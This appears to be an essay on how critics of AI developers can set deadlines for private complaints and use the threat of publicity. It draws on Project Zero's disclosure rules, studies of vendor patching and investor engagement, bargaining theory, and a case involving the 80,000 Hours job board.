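From 2021 until 13 November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If a vendor released a patch in that time, Project Zero waited another 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Details of a flaw patched on day 83 would appear on day 113. If there was no patch, Project Zero published the details on day 90.

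A vendor that expected to be slightly late could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. Project Zero agreed only if the vendor committed to shipping the patch within that time, and then published on day 120. If attackers were already using a flaw, the deadline was seven days instead of 90, with three days' grace. If a vendor refused to fix a flaw, the team published the report without waiting and included its own assessment of the refusal.

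In July 2025 Tim Willis of Project Zero announced a trial in which the team would tell the public about each report within about a week of making it. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Its main purpose was to alert other companies that build the vendor's code into their own products and have to pass the fix on. Willis accepted that it would bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no such companies downstream. Many businesses build products on a frontier developer's models, so a similar notice about an AI flaw would be useful to them as well as putting pressure on the developer.

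By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had applied its 90-day deadline to 2,131 issues. Vendors fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 95 without a patch. Of 1,927 issues since February 2015, when the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the grace period, and missed both dates for 60. Google extended a deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, got 216 days.

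For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for fixes. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Once vendors faced deadlines, one responded 40% faster to bugs in the same product over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

The breakdown since 2015 also hints that vendors work to a deadline. Vendors fixed 80% of the 298 issues still open on day 90 within the next two weeks. That is about 55% of the remaining issues each week, compared with an average of roughly 14% a week during the first 90 days. Patches that take about three months to write could also explain some of the jump.

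None of this proves that the deadline caused the high rate of fixes. Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws it reported without a deadline, and it describes the earlier period only loosely. Its connection to Google, its unusually careful reports and the patches it often suggests may also have helped. Vendors may have become faster over the same years for other reasons. Some of the speed probably came from delaying other fixes, since Project Zero concedes that certain vendors put its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline.

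A frontier developer could probably keep to a schedule like Project Zero's for a narrow flaw, such as an odd phrase that switches off a safety filter. But most complaints about AI companies are less clear-cut than the bugs Project Zero reports, whose seriousness it and the vendors rarely dispute.

### Does publicity speed up a fix?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tried to measure the effect of disclosure directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that listed software flaws, and CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passes reports on to vendors. Some of the flaws became public before a patch existed and others did not. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

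The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports that at any given moment, a vendor that has not yet released a patch is nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw is public. The finding held up in another public data set. Vendors were also slower to deal with flaws that did not come through CERT/CC, perhaps because the centre had better contacts and its analysis was useful. A critic of an AI developer might likewise get a quicker answer by sending the complaint through someone the company already takes seriously.

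Arora also worked on the theory, with Rahul Telang and Hao Xu. Their *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) models a planner who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor who then decides when to patch it. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can correct this by shortening the period of secrecy. Immediate disclosure would expose users before anyone could help them, but a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. An AI developer is in a similar position whenever a risk falls mainly on people other than its customers and shareholders.

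The measurements are less certain than the theory. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that this was because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. But after using a statistical model to account for severity, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average, with a gap of around 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. The model fitted the data poorly, and a later version raised the average to 63%.

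Even this partial support for Arora's result may rest on a misreading. The post uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient ordinarily means that the event, here a patch, comes sooner. The coefficients for private reporting in The Shape of Code are positive on average, so they seem to show that private reports led to faster patches, as in the raw comparison. The coefficients for open-source vendors and severe flaws are also positive, and Arora and colleagues found that patches came faster in both cases, which supports this reading of the signs. For 2003 alone, the effect of private reporting reverses.

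The 137% estimate comes from a more careful analysis than the blog post, whose poor model does not overturn it. But the result depends on how an analyst separates the effect of publicity from the kind of flaw that people choose to publicise. The estimate therefore gives critics of AI developers a reason to expect some effect, but it isn't reliable enough to use in calculations.

Publicity can also do harm. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies' security teams also took longer to deal with the problem, even after the patch came out. The researchers caution that published code may make attacks easier to detect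 without making them more common.

These results are compatible with Arora's because they concern companies that install patches, while Arora's concern the vendors that write them. Publicity could lead a vendor to release a patch sooner and still leave its customers worse off. How much this danger applies to AI depends on what the critic publishes. A working jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, helps attackers much as exploit code does, but a post about a safety report that never appeared doesn't help them.

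### Talks with no fixed date

Large investors also press companies in private, usually without a deadline. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined private talks with American companies about environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. Investors got what they wanted 18% of the time, and success took about a year and a half. Success was more likely where the company worried about its reputation and had the capacity to make the change. These investors were shareholders in listed companies, with votes and access that most critics of AI developers lack.

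Bauer, Derwall and Tissen (2022), in *Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues*, studied 7,415 such efforts at 2,465 companies around the world from 2007 to 2020. They found that 19.9% succeeded, and that the successful ones took a median of 14 months. The two rates are close partly because both studies used records from the same asset manager, so they don't confirm each other fully independently. Some efforts were also unfinished when the records ended and may have succeeded later.

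If, as these figures suggest, about a fifth of efforts succeed and half of those successes take longer than 14 months, the average chance of success in any one week is under 0.2%. Under the waiting rule, a private fix would then have to be worth nearly 600 weeks of harm to justify waiting. Investors can wait because they usually mean to keep the shares anyway and can talk to hundreds of companies at once. A critic who believes that a model is endangering people now cannot reason the same way.

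Deadlines explain at most part of the difference between 19.9% for investors and 95.5% for Project Zero. A security patch is a small change that nearly everyone agrees is needed, whereas investors ask for new policies, targets or disclosures that managers may think are a bad idea. Policy critics usually ask AI developers for changes more like those investors request.

Bauer and colleagues' most useful finding for critics is that efforts with only one contact succeeded 1.45% of the time, compared with 44.16% for those with several. Calls and meetings worked better than emails and letters, and the manager did better when other investors joined in. Some of this gap must come from selection, because investors keep talking to companies that show interest and drop the ones that don't. Still, a critic who gives up on private talks after one unanswered email has tried something that almost never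 works.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have begun to adapt the security routine to AI. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and others proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected company. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues described a form they built that does some of this. It has six required fields, covers any kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers, government agencies and databases.

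The form's designers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some developers have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure. People who receive reports said it was critical to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, because this affects which problems they deal with first. Only the CERT and Google forms include this question.

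A critic with a deadline should state it near the top of the report's text, since the form probably has no box for it. The critic should also ask for confirmation that someone has received the report, and count the waiting time from that confirmation. If none comes from any of the company's channels after a second attempt, the critic can start counting anyway.

Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even though the same trick may work on several companies' models, so the critic may have to tell each company separately. A single publication date for all of them is best, because a post about one company's model would reveal the flaw to anyone who wanted to try it on another's. Longpre and colleagues ask policymakers to weigh researchers' incentives against the prevention of harm when considering how long the wait should be, but the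 critic still has to choose a specific length.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Security researchers now doubt the best-known deadline, 90 days. In May 2026, one essay argued that language models had made the old timelines meaningless. An excerpt in OODA Loop's *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* urges companies to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and patch it immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports a warning that AI can turn a patch into an attack in 30 minutes. If so, keeping the details secret for 30 days after a patch protects hardly anyone. In June 2026, Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* highlighted an article calling for governments, software vendors and emergency organisations to coordinate much faster repairs.

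Project Zero accepted most of this argument in November. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Besides the speed of attackers, Silvanovich noted that several people may now find the same flaw independently, and that the team was finding several flaws a week in programs where it had once found a few a year. The team no longer had time to negotiate over grace periods or whether a flaw was really fixed, so it dropped the grace period and stopped making publication depend on a fix.

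Project Zero made its timetable gradual in response to the vendors it deals with most. They said an aggressive deadline would make them fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones. They also warned that vendors who could not meet a deadline might stop trying. The second objection applies to critics of AI developers too. A company given three days to do a month of testing has no more reason to hurry than a company with no deadline, because the critic will publish no matter what the company does.

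Shorter deadlines also put more work on whoever has to write the fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who handles flaw reports for large open-source projects, agreed with another programmer that anyone who goes public should at least use AI to supply a possible patch. Dahlman (2026) pointed out in the same discussion that the mailing lists concerned already allow no more than 14 days of secrecy. Someone asking a developer for a safety policy can follow Stanley's advice by enclosing a draft. The company can then answer sooner and will find it harder to say that the request was unclear.

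The argument that faster attackers justify shorter deadlines applies to flaws in AI models, which other people can find and abuse while the critic waits. It has little bearing on a broken promise, which does not become more dangerous when somebody else notices it. A critic may still need a short deadline for a broken promise, but only if the company is about to release a model or make another decision that is hard to reverse.

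Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details on a set date whether or not the vendor has fixed it, which would also be a poor model for such complaints. A vendor still gains by patching early, because its users are safe when the details appear. A company that has just published an overdue safety report gains much less if the critic still criticizes it publicly on the set date.

### Notice before a critical post

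A critic who has decided to publish still has to decide how much warning to give. People have argued about this for years on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site where many people who work on AI safety read and write. Vaintrob, in *Productive criticism*, tentatively suggests giving an organisation a week or two. Vaintrob's template emails state the day of publication, often with an earlier date for corrections, and say whether the critic is willing to change the draft. One of them limits the critic to a single round of replies. The dates are fixed because an open-ended delay can let the organisation block publication without openly objecting. Critics can skip the warning if the matter is urgent, or if they expect hostility, bad faith or pressure not to publish.

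The EA Forum's moderators encourage advance notice in almost all cases but do not punish anyone who skips it. Some users object even to this encouragement, arguing that each extra task prevents some criticism from appearing and that critics should clear up misunderstandings in public, where other readers may share them. In *Run Posts By Orgs*, jefftk supports advance notice but admits that having to wait a week can stop some people from writing at all, and asks organisations not to push for more time.

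Vague dates cause trouble as well. In a 2025 dispute between Vetted Causes, which reviews charities, and the animal charity Sinergia, an adviser in *Request for guidance* complained that "eventually" did not usefully indicate when a post would appear. The adviser recommended allowing about a week and saying at the start whether the critic would edit the draft or was only giving the charity time to prepare an answer.

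*Poll*, a thread on the same question, asked people to imagine an organisation with about seven staff and used a week as the midpoint of its scale. One participant preferred two weeks, and another wanted three because somebody might be on holiday. *Poll* also suggested that critics could waive notice for executives of a company like Anthropic, who would never come to the forum to defend themselves. That is a fair reason not to give a frontier developer long to draft a reply, since it has a press office for the purpose, but a weaker reason not to contact the company at all, since that office could catch a mistake like Elmore's.

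A week's notice gives a company time to correct factual errors and write a response, but not to change its conduct. A critic who wants the company to change should therefore not present such notice as a serious attempt to settle the matter privately.

### Choosing a period

Thirty days is a sensible default for a flaw in a model that people can already use. Project Zero will reach that figure in 2028, and many AI flaws should be quicker to repair than flaws in ordinary software, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it without waiting for users to install anything. Seven days is enough if people are already using the flaw to cause harm. If the only remedy is to retrain the model, the critic can allow up to 90 days, provided the developer commits to a date. If the company has published the weights, it cannot repair downloaded copies, so a long wait does little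 except give it time to warn the people who have them. After the deadline, the critic can describe the flaw and its severity without publishing a dangerous method.

A company needs less time to respond about a broken commitment because it already knows what it promised and whether it has done it. Two weeks is enough for a real answer. The critic can add up to 14 days, as in Project Zero's old grace period, but only if the company names the day it will fix the problem. That brings the total to about a month. A planned release shortens the wait, and a friendly reply without a date should not extend it.

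A researcher who only wants to argue against a developer's policy does not need to set a deadline, because a deadline will not settle the disagreement. If the post also makes claims about the company's conduct, the researcher should give the company a week's notice. When a critic has asked for a decision, such as whether to let outside experts test models before release, three months is a reasonable time for the company's leaders to say yes or no. European law gives employers about as long to respond to a whistleblower's internal report. Carrying out the decision may take much longer, as it usually does when investors ask a company for changes. If the answer is yes, the critic should ask for interim dates, such as when the company will choose the testers and when they will get access to a model.

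## How the prospect of publicity strengthens private talks

A company that receives a private complaint usually knows that the critic could publish it, which gives the critic leverage in the talks. The amount of leverage depends on what the company expects to happen if it refuses the specific change or answer the critic wants, and what it expects if it agrees. Whether a threat to publish is fair or legal is a separate question from whether it works.

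### A game with two moves

The developer moves first and either grants the ask or refuses. The critic then decides whether to publish. Granting the ask has a concession cost, such as staff time, a delay or an embarrassing disclosure. Publicity does the developer some amount of harm, H. Let p be the chance that the critic publishes after a refusal, and q the chance that the critic publishes even after a concession. Refusing costs the developer p × H on average, and conceding costs it the concession cost plus q × H. The developer therefore does better by conceding if

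(p − q) × H ≥ concession cost.

Suppose publication would do the company 30 units of harm and conceding would do it 10. The company then has reason to concede only if p, the chance of publication after a refusal, exceeds q, the chance after a concession, by at least one third. If p is 80% and q is 10%, conceding reduces the expected harm from publication by 21, more than the 10 it inflicts, so the company concedes. If p is 90% and q is 70%, publication is more likely in either case, but conceding reduces the expected harm by only 6, so the company refuses.

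The developer also has to consider whether the critic would really publish. Suppose the critic values the attention that publishing would draw to the problem at 5, and the harm from lost time, legal risk and lost goodwill at 8. Publishing after the developer has refused would leave the critic 3 worse off, so the critic keeps quiet. The threat is a bluff, and a developer that knows these numbers can ignore the letter, however fierce it is.

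Now suppose the critic expects to deal with AI companies again, and a reputation for keeping one's word is worth 4. Backing down would forfeit that reputation, so publishing now leaves the critic 1 better off than backing down. This makes the threat credible, meaning the developer believes the critic would carry it out. The developer would rather lose 10 by conceding than 30 from publication, so it concedes and the critic doesn't have to publish.

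In practice, the developer doesn't know the critic's numbers. If it trusts critics to keep quiet after a concession, it should concede whenever it thinks at least a third of such letters come from people who will follow through. Bluffers can therefore benefit from the credibility of more serious critics, but each exposed bluff makes the next letter easier to ignore. The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A press office may dread the publicity while the product team would bear the burden of the concession, so the company's response depends on who reads the letter.

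### Restraint and credit

A critic who will publish equally harshly whatever the company does has no leverage, because concessions would not soften the criticism. People who enjoy publicity can end up in this position. If publishing brings the critic a benefit of 9 and a harm of 8, the net gain of 1 will tempt them to publish even after getting what they asked for. A reputation worth 4 solves this problem too, since breaking a promise to stay quiet would lose the critic 4 to gain 1.

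The critic doesn't have to promise complete silence. Suppose a critical post would do the company 30 units of harm, while a post that describes the problem and credits the company for fixing it would do 5. Conceding spares the company 25 units. If the critic plans to publish a post that does 22 units of harm even after a fix, conceding spares the company only 8, so it has no reason to accept a cost of 10 to concede.

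*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains that threats and promises both make the critic's behaviour depend on the company's. But a promise, unlike a threat, burdens the critic when it succeeds rather than when it fails. Keeping a promise often means a campaigner has to praise a company that still does things the campaigner hates. When the restaurant chain Popeyes made a commitment on chicken welfare, the group Mercy for Animals publicly commended it. Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, doubts that whoever wrote the press release thought Popeyes had absolved itself. He reads the statement as a signal to Popeyes and its competitors that progress would bring them praise.

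A critic also loses a threat by carrying it out. If a single post does all 30 units of harm, conceding the next day spares the company nothing except further coverage. If the critic could still organise an open letter that would do another 15, the company has a reason to make a concession that would hurt it by 10, but not if the letter would add only 5. This is a good argument for having several public steps, provided that the remaining ones would hurt the company more than conceding would.

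### Committing in advance

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how negotiators can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their own freedom. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or refuse it.

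A critic who would lose by publishing has no reason to publish once the developer has refused a request. Before the developer answers, though, the critic has good reason to make a binding commitment to publish if refused, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In Schelling's account, the more certain it is that a refusal will be punished, the less likely the punishment is to happen.

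Schelling's remarks on secrecy matter most for private talks. Negotiators can stake their public reputation only if other people will learn what they demanded and how the matter ended. If a critic threatens a company in a private email and then backs down, only the company knows. Backing down may still damage the critic's standing in later talks with that company, but it won't affect anyone else's opinion of the critic.

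An organisation can avoid this problem by publishing a policy that sets how long every developer has to answer and what will follow. Project Zero's deadlines work this way. Schelling thought commitments were more convincing when they rested on a principle, which helps explain why a uniform period is more believable. Making an exception for one developer would put that principle at risk.

A critic can also make publication partly automatic, for example by giving a finished post to a coalition that will release it on a fixed day unless the missing safety report has appeared. The developer then has what lawyers call the last clear chance to prevent the damage. The arrangement holds only if the coalition's members stick to it. Schelling noted that the seller of the house could find the third party and bargain for the buyer's release from the bet, which gets harder as more people are involved.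 The coalition should still be free to stop the release if the company shows that the complaint is wrong.

A record of following through is probably a watchdog's most convincing commitment, but it takes years to build. The watchdog could list each complaint with its date, deadline and outcome. The list should include cases where a company conceded and the watchdog held back as promised, because published cases alone would show only that the watchdog is willing to publish. Companies may dislike having their concessions advertised, so some entries might have to record only that the parties settled.

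Established groups have an advantage in these talks. According to Schelling, a negotiator is stronger if they can point to other negotiations that a retreat would damage. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to consider its reputation in future cases. A lone researcher with a single complaint can borrow this kind of reputation by sending the complaint through an organisation that deals with many developers. Companies use the same argument against critics when they say that giving in to one would mean giving in to all of them.

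Developers can also commit themselves. Schelling's best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, which a developer could do by releasing a model early. Critics who give long notice of a complaint about a release run this risk. Both sides may also publicly take positions they cannot abandon. Critics can make it easier for a company to concede by accepting a face-saving account, such as that the report was already on its way. They should be warier of a concession that can't be compared with what they asked for, like the fringe benefits an employer offers instead of a wage rise in one of Schelling's examples. Cognition's acceptable use policy was a concession of this kind.

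### Demands, rewards and threatened harm

The two-move game has a fixed demand and a fixed threat. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007), the activist chooses both. A campaign consists of a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a harm if the company refuses. The company gives in if the reward and the harm add up to at least the profit it would lose by complying.

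The activist spends resources on the reward only if the company gives in, and on the harm only if it refuses. Some companies will never give in, and the activist knows only the probability, s, that this one is responsive. When s is high, the activist can threaten a lot of harm because it will rarely have to carry it out.

In Baron and Diermeier's example, each unit of change is worth γ to the activist and costs the company η. A reward of r costs the activist αr², and a harm of h costs βh². If the company has a probability s of being responsive, the activist does best to offer a reward of γ/(2ηα), threaten a harm of sγ/(2ηβ(1 − s)) and demand (r + h)/η units of change. Suppose γ is 4 and η, α and β are all 1. If s is 50%, the activist should offer a reward of 2, threaten a harm of 2 and demand 4 units of change. If s is 80%, the reward is still 2, but the threatened harm rises to 8 and the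 demand to 10.

Companies that listen to critics therefore attract tougher campaigns, which gives them a reason to look more stubborn than they are. Johnston noticed a related problem in a campaign that ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had admitted that their technology could end in catastrophe. He thought it was good for executives to say this openly, but worried that they would stop if campaigners used the quotations against them. Similarly, a company might not publish an imperfect safety policy if doing so brings it more criticism than having no policy.

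In Baron and Diermeier's model, even a responsive company fights if the activist will follow a victory by demanding as much as possible. If the activist can commit not to exploit a victory, a responsive company concedes immediately and only a stubborn one fights. Similarly, a company won't improve its conduct in advance if the activist will treat the improvement as the starting point for the next demand, unless improving leads the activist to target another company instead. An activist with several possible targets can make the companies compete to look less attractive as targets than the others.

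The activist wins a fight with probability θh/(θh + f), where h is the harm, θ is the public's support for the campaign, and f is the effort the company puts into fighting. If h and f are both 10 and θ is 1, the chance is 50%, and doubling public support raises it to 67%. A developer can fight with lawyers as well as press statements. Tyler Johnston discusses the subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its non-profit critics in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

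This is all theory about campaigns against companies in general. It can help a critic of an AI developer decide which promises to make, but it can't show how large a threat a particular developer would take seriously.

### When a regulator is involved

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist deals only with companies. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add a regulator and find that its presence reverses who gains when a company can fix a problem voluntarily. Their examples are consumer boycotts. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months. Nestlé made no credible voluntary change during years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, but governments intervened, and India effectively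 banned the promotions in 2003.

If there is no regulator, an activist can get results only by persuading the company to change, and would have no reason to boycott a company that couldn't credibly change. The ability to change therefore helps the activist but hurts the company by making it worth targeting.

A regulator can force the company to change, but a voluntary fix would be better for both of them. If the company couldn't fix the problem itself, the regulator would act at once. Because it can, the regulator waits in the hope that it will, and the company takes advantage by delaying. In this case, the company's ability to change helps the company and leaves the activist worse off.

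In the model, the company and the regulator both act at unpredictable times. Suppose both discount the future by 10% a year. The change is worth 10 a year to the regulator, minus 2 a year for administration if the regulator imposes it. It costs the company 10 a year, plus 5 a year in red tape if the regulator imposes it. The company then acts voluntarily at a rate of 0.4 a year and the regulator steps in at a rate of 0.2. The average wait is 20 months, and the company acts first two times out of three. If administration costs 4 a year instead of 2, the company's rate drops to 0.15, the average wait grows to nearly three years, and the regulator acts first 57% of the time. A regulator with higher administration costs is more likely to end up imposing the change because the company exploits its reluctance.

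A boycott makes the company more likely to change voluntarily when there is no regulator. When there is one, the boycott makes the regulator more likely to step in, while the company's own rate of change stays the same if the regulator doesn't mind the boycott itself. If regulators dislike public rows, as many probably do, the company would act faster during a boycott.

Egorov and Harstad's model without a regulator also suggests that much of publicity's effect comes before anyone uses it. The more the start of a boycott would damage a company's reputation, the more likely the company is to change beforehand. But in the outcome they concentrate on, higher continuing losses during a boycott make success less likely. The company will hold out under heavy losses only if it expects the activist to give up soon, so the long fights that do occur often end with the activist giving up.

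American critics of AI developers face a mix of these situations. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's account of the legislation, names California, New York and Illinois as states that have advanced frontier safety laws. Federal oversight is weaker. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations were asking the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security.

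In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken a California law, SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI found its own safety rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Johnston called the law's requirements very low, since a company can adopt any safety plan it likes as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

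Laws like this make publicity more harmful to a developer, because a public complaint about a broken safety plan may lead to an investigation. They also make new promises riskier, since a company could face legal trouble for breaking them. A critic in California may thus find it easier to get a developer to keep an old commitment than to make a new one. If the company keeps delaying, Egorov and Harstad's model suggests that the critic should aim the public steps at the regulator.

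### Whether any campaign can cost enough

Johnston raised a more basic objection when he was moving from The Humane League to AI campaigning. His experience with food companies had convinced him that a company gives in when it expects to lose more from the campaign than from meeting the demand. A company that switches to cage-free eggs can start within weeks or months and pays somewhat more for one ingredient, which is a fairly small and limited expense. A developer that slows down may lose its place in a race for an enormously valuable technology, and Johnston saw no obvious limit to that loss. He pointed to the alarm at Google, which had more than 90% of the search market, when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. In the game, a company that would lose more by conceding than it would from publicity will refuse even if it is certain that the critic will publish.

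He later became less sure. Another advocate pointed out that a race also makes small disruptions more expensive. If a few weeks' lead is worth billions, a campaign that delays the company by a few weeks, or drives away a large customer or several good researchers, does far more damage than it would to a supermarket. This reply is reasonable, but it applies only to campaigns that can cause such losses, and a critical blog post rarely does.

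A better answer is that most requests don't require a developer to slow down. The costs in the following table are invented. The last column shows how much more likely publication must be after a refusal than after a concession if publicity would do 30 units of harm.

| Ask | Main cost to the developer | Concession cost | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a false statement | Slight embarrassment | 1 | 3% |
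| Publish an overdue safety report | Staff time; awkward results | 3 | 10% |
| Write or extend a safety policy | Duties that critics can check later | 6 | 20% |
| Let outsiders test a model before release | Secrets, staff time, perhaps some delay | 12 | 40% |
| Delay a major model by several months | Lost revenue and ground lost to rivals | 60 | Impossible |

Developers' recent conduct fits this ordering fairly well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, and that Meta published a more detailed framework. It also urges Google DeepMind to reverse its backsliding on commitments to pause. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project reports that safety commitments seem to give way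 when they conflict with releasing a model. Both organisations campaign on AI safety. Neither finding shows that critics caused the easier changes to the frameworks, which new laws might have prompted instead.

Requests that are easy to meet may also achieve little. Johnston warned that pressure can lead companies to work harder at looking better than at being better, and a vague policy is a good way to look better. The critic should look for the least demanding request that would still change what the company does. Some demanding requests can also be narrowed. Finishing one named test before release may delay a developer by a week, while a general demand for delay could hold it up for months. If the critic gets several developers to accept the same condition, each of them falls less far behind the others.

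Sometimes nobody yet knows exactly what to ask for. Animal groups, for example, wanted farms to use slower-growing chickens but didn't know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use breeds that a certifier would approve once research at the University of Guelph was complete. Johnston wanted a trusted body to do the same for AI tests, so that a developer could commit to whatever tests that body later approved. The promise would be specific enough to check even though the details came later. It might also be easier to obtain before the developer knows which of its models would fail.

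### A two-week notice to 80,000 Hours

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the frontier developers, once sent a letter with a deadline to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. The organisation is not an AI developer, and it depends on the goodwill of EA Forum readers, so it was probably easier to embarrass there than a company like OpenAI would be.

The 80,000 Hours job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Ellen complained that applicants got no warning about the companies' conduct and that some of the jobs, such as IT support, had little to do with safety. He also thought the listings made the companies look more careful than they were. He preferred to handle the matter privately, but said he would share his concerns in public if he didn't get an answer that sufficiently addressed them within two weeks.

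80,000 Hours took down one of the jobs Ellen had flagged, a software engineering position at OpenAI, saying the role now looked more focused on making AI more capable than it had in the original advertisement. Similar jobs stayed on the job board, still without a warning. Ellen published his letter about nine months after sending it.

The letter met few of the conditions for a strong threat. It listed many complaints but not the changes that would be enough to prevent publication, so staff could not tell what they would gain by making any particular change. Ellen then waited many months past the deadline. Whatever his reasons, anyone at 80,000 Hours who remembered the deadline would have had grounds to think he was bluffing.

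Conceding was also harder than it might look. The head of the job board later explained that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the board sometimes listed jobs that seemed useful at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. Dropping those jobs would have meant changing what the board was for. Publicity also did little harm. Many of the comments under Ellen's post were about whether safety researchers should work at AI companies at all, and 80,000 Hours had plenty of allies on that question.

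A larger change came in 2024, after the news about OpenAI's agreements with departing staff. When another forum user called on 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI entirely, the head of the board replied that it had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Job cards for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now linked to an article on the arguments about working at such companies. After the discussion, 80,000 Hours also rewrote its disclaimer. Ellen may have made staff readier to act, but the head of the board attributed the cuts to a loss of confidence in OpenAI.

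Ellen could have begun with a narrower request, asking 80,000 Hours to add a link to criticism of the companies next to each of their listings by a certain date. In return, he could have offered to thank it publicly and leave the other complaints for six months. The organisation later did something similar voluntarily, so the change must have been manageable.

### Candour and access

Threats can damage the relationship that makes private talks useful. An employee who fears that a critic will publish the conversation stops writing frank emails, and the company may leave further replies to its lawyers. In a request for donations, The Midas Project acknowledged a related risk, that its campaigns might polarise staff at AI companies and put them off safety concerns.

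How much this matters depends on what the critic has to lose. A researcher who talks to a developer's safety team every month may learn things that no public campaign would reveal, while an outsider whose emails go unanswered has no access to protect. Access also makes a critic's threats less believable. The critic in the first example gained 1 by carrying out the threat, once reputation was included. If publishing also ended private access worth 6, the critic would lose 5 and the threat would again be a bluff. A company can therefore weaken its critics, even unintentionally, by meeting with them often.

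Some movements deal with this by dividing the work between groups. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes how pressure from the Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the office supplier Staples. A single critic can at least keep the threat separate from the conversation by promising never to publish what staff say in confidence and threatening to publish only the complaint. Posting this policy on a public website also helps, because the critic can mention it once and keep the letters friendly.

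The timing of the threat also matters. Suppose the critic values a fix at 20 and the candour lost by making a threat at 6. If a friendly request has a 40% chance of success and a threat would raise it to 60%, the threat adds an expected gain of only 4, which is less than the loss. After a month without an answer, a friendly request may have only a 10% chance, while a threat might still have 50%. The threat then adds an expected gain of 8, which outweighs the lost candour.

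## The line between a warning and blackmail

A critic who tells a developer to change something or face a public complaint makes the same kind of proposal as a blackmailer. Anyone may publish a true criticism of a company or ask it to change, but threatening to publish in order to get something can be a crime, even if the criticism is true. This puzzle is known as the paradox of blackmail, and *Blackmail is surprisingly hard to define*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, treats it as central to blackmail law.

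The law can, without contradiction, ban a combination of acts that are each lawful, as it does with drinking and driving. But the ban on blackmail still needs a reason, and which letters to an AI developer it should cover depends on that reason.

### Why blackmail might be wrong

The law professor James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to somebody else. Suppose a man discovers that an executive has stolen from her company and demands money to keep quiet. His power over her comes from the company's interest in recovering its money and the state's interest in prosecuting her, but he uses it to enrich himself. On this view, a group that presses a developer to publish overdue test results is not acting like a blackmailer, because the people the model might endanger benefit. If the group asks for a donation instead, it is using those people's leverage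 to benefit itself.

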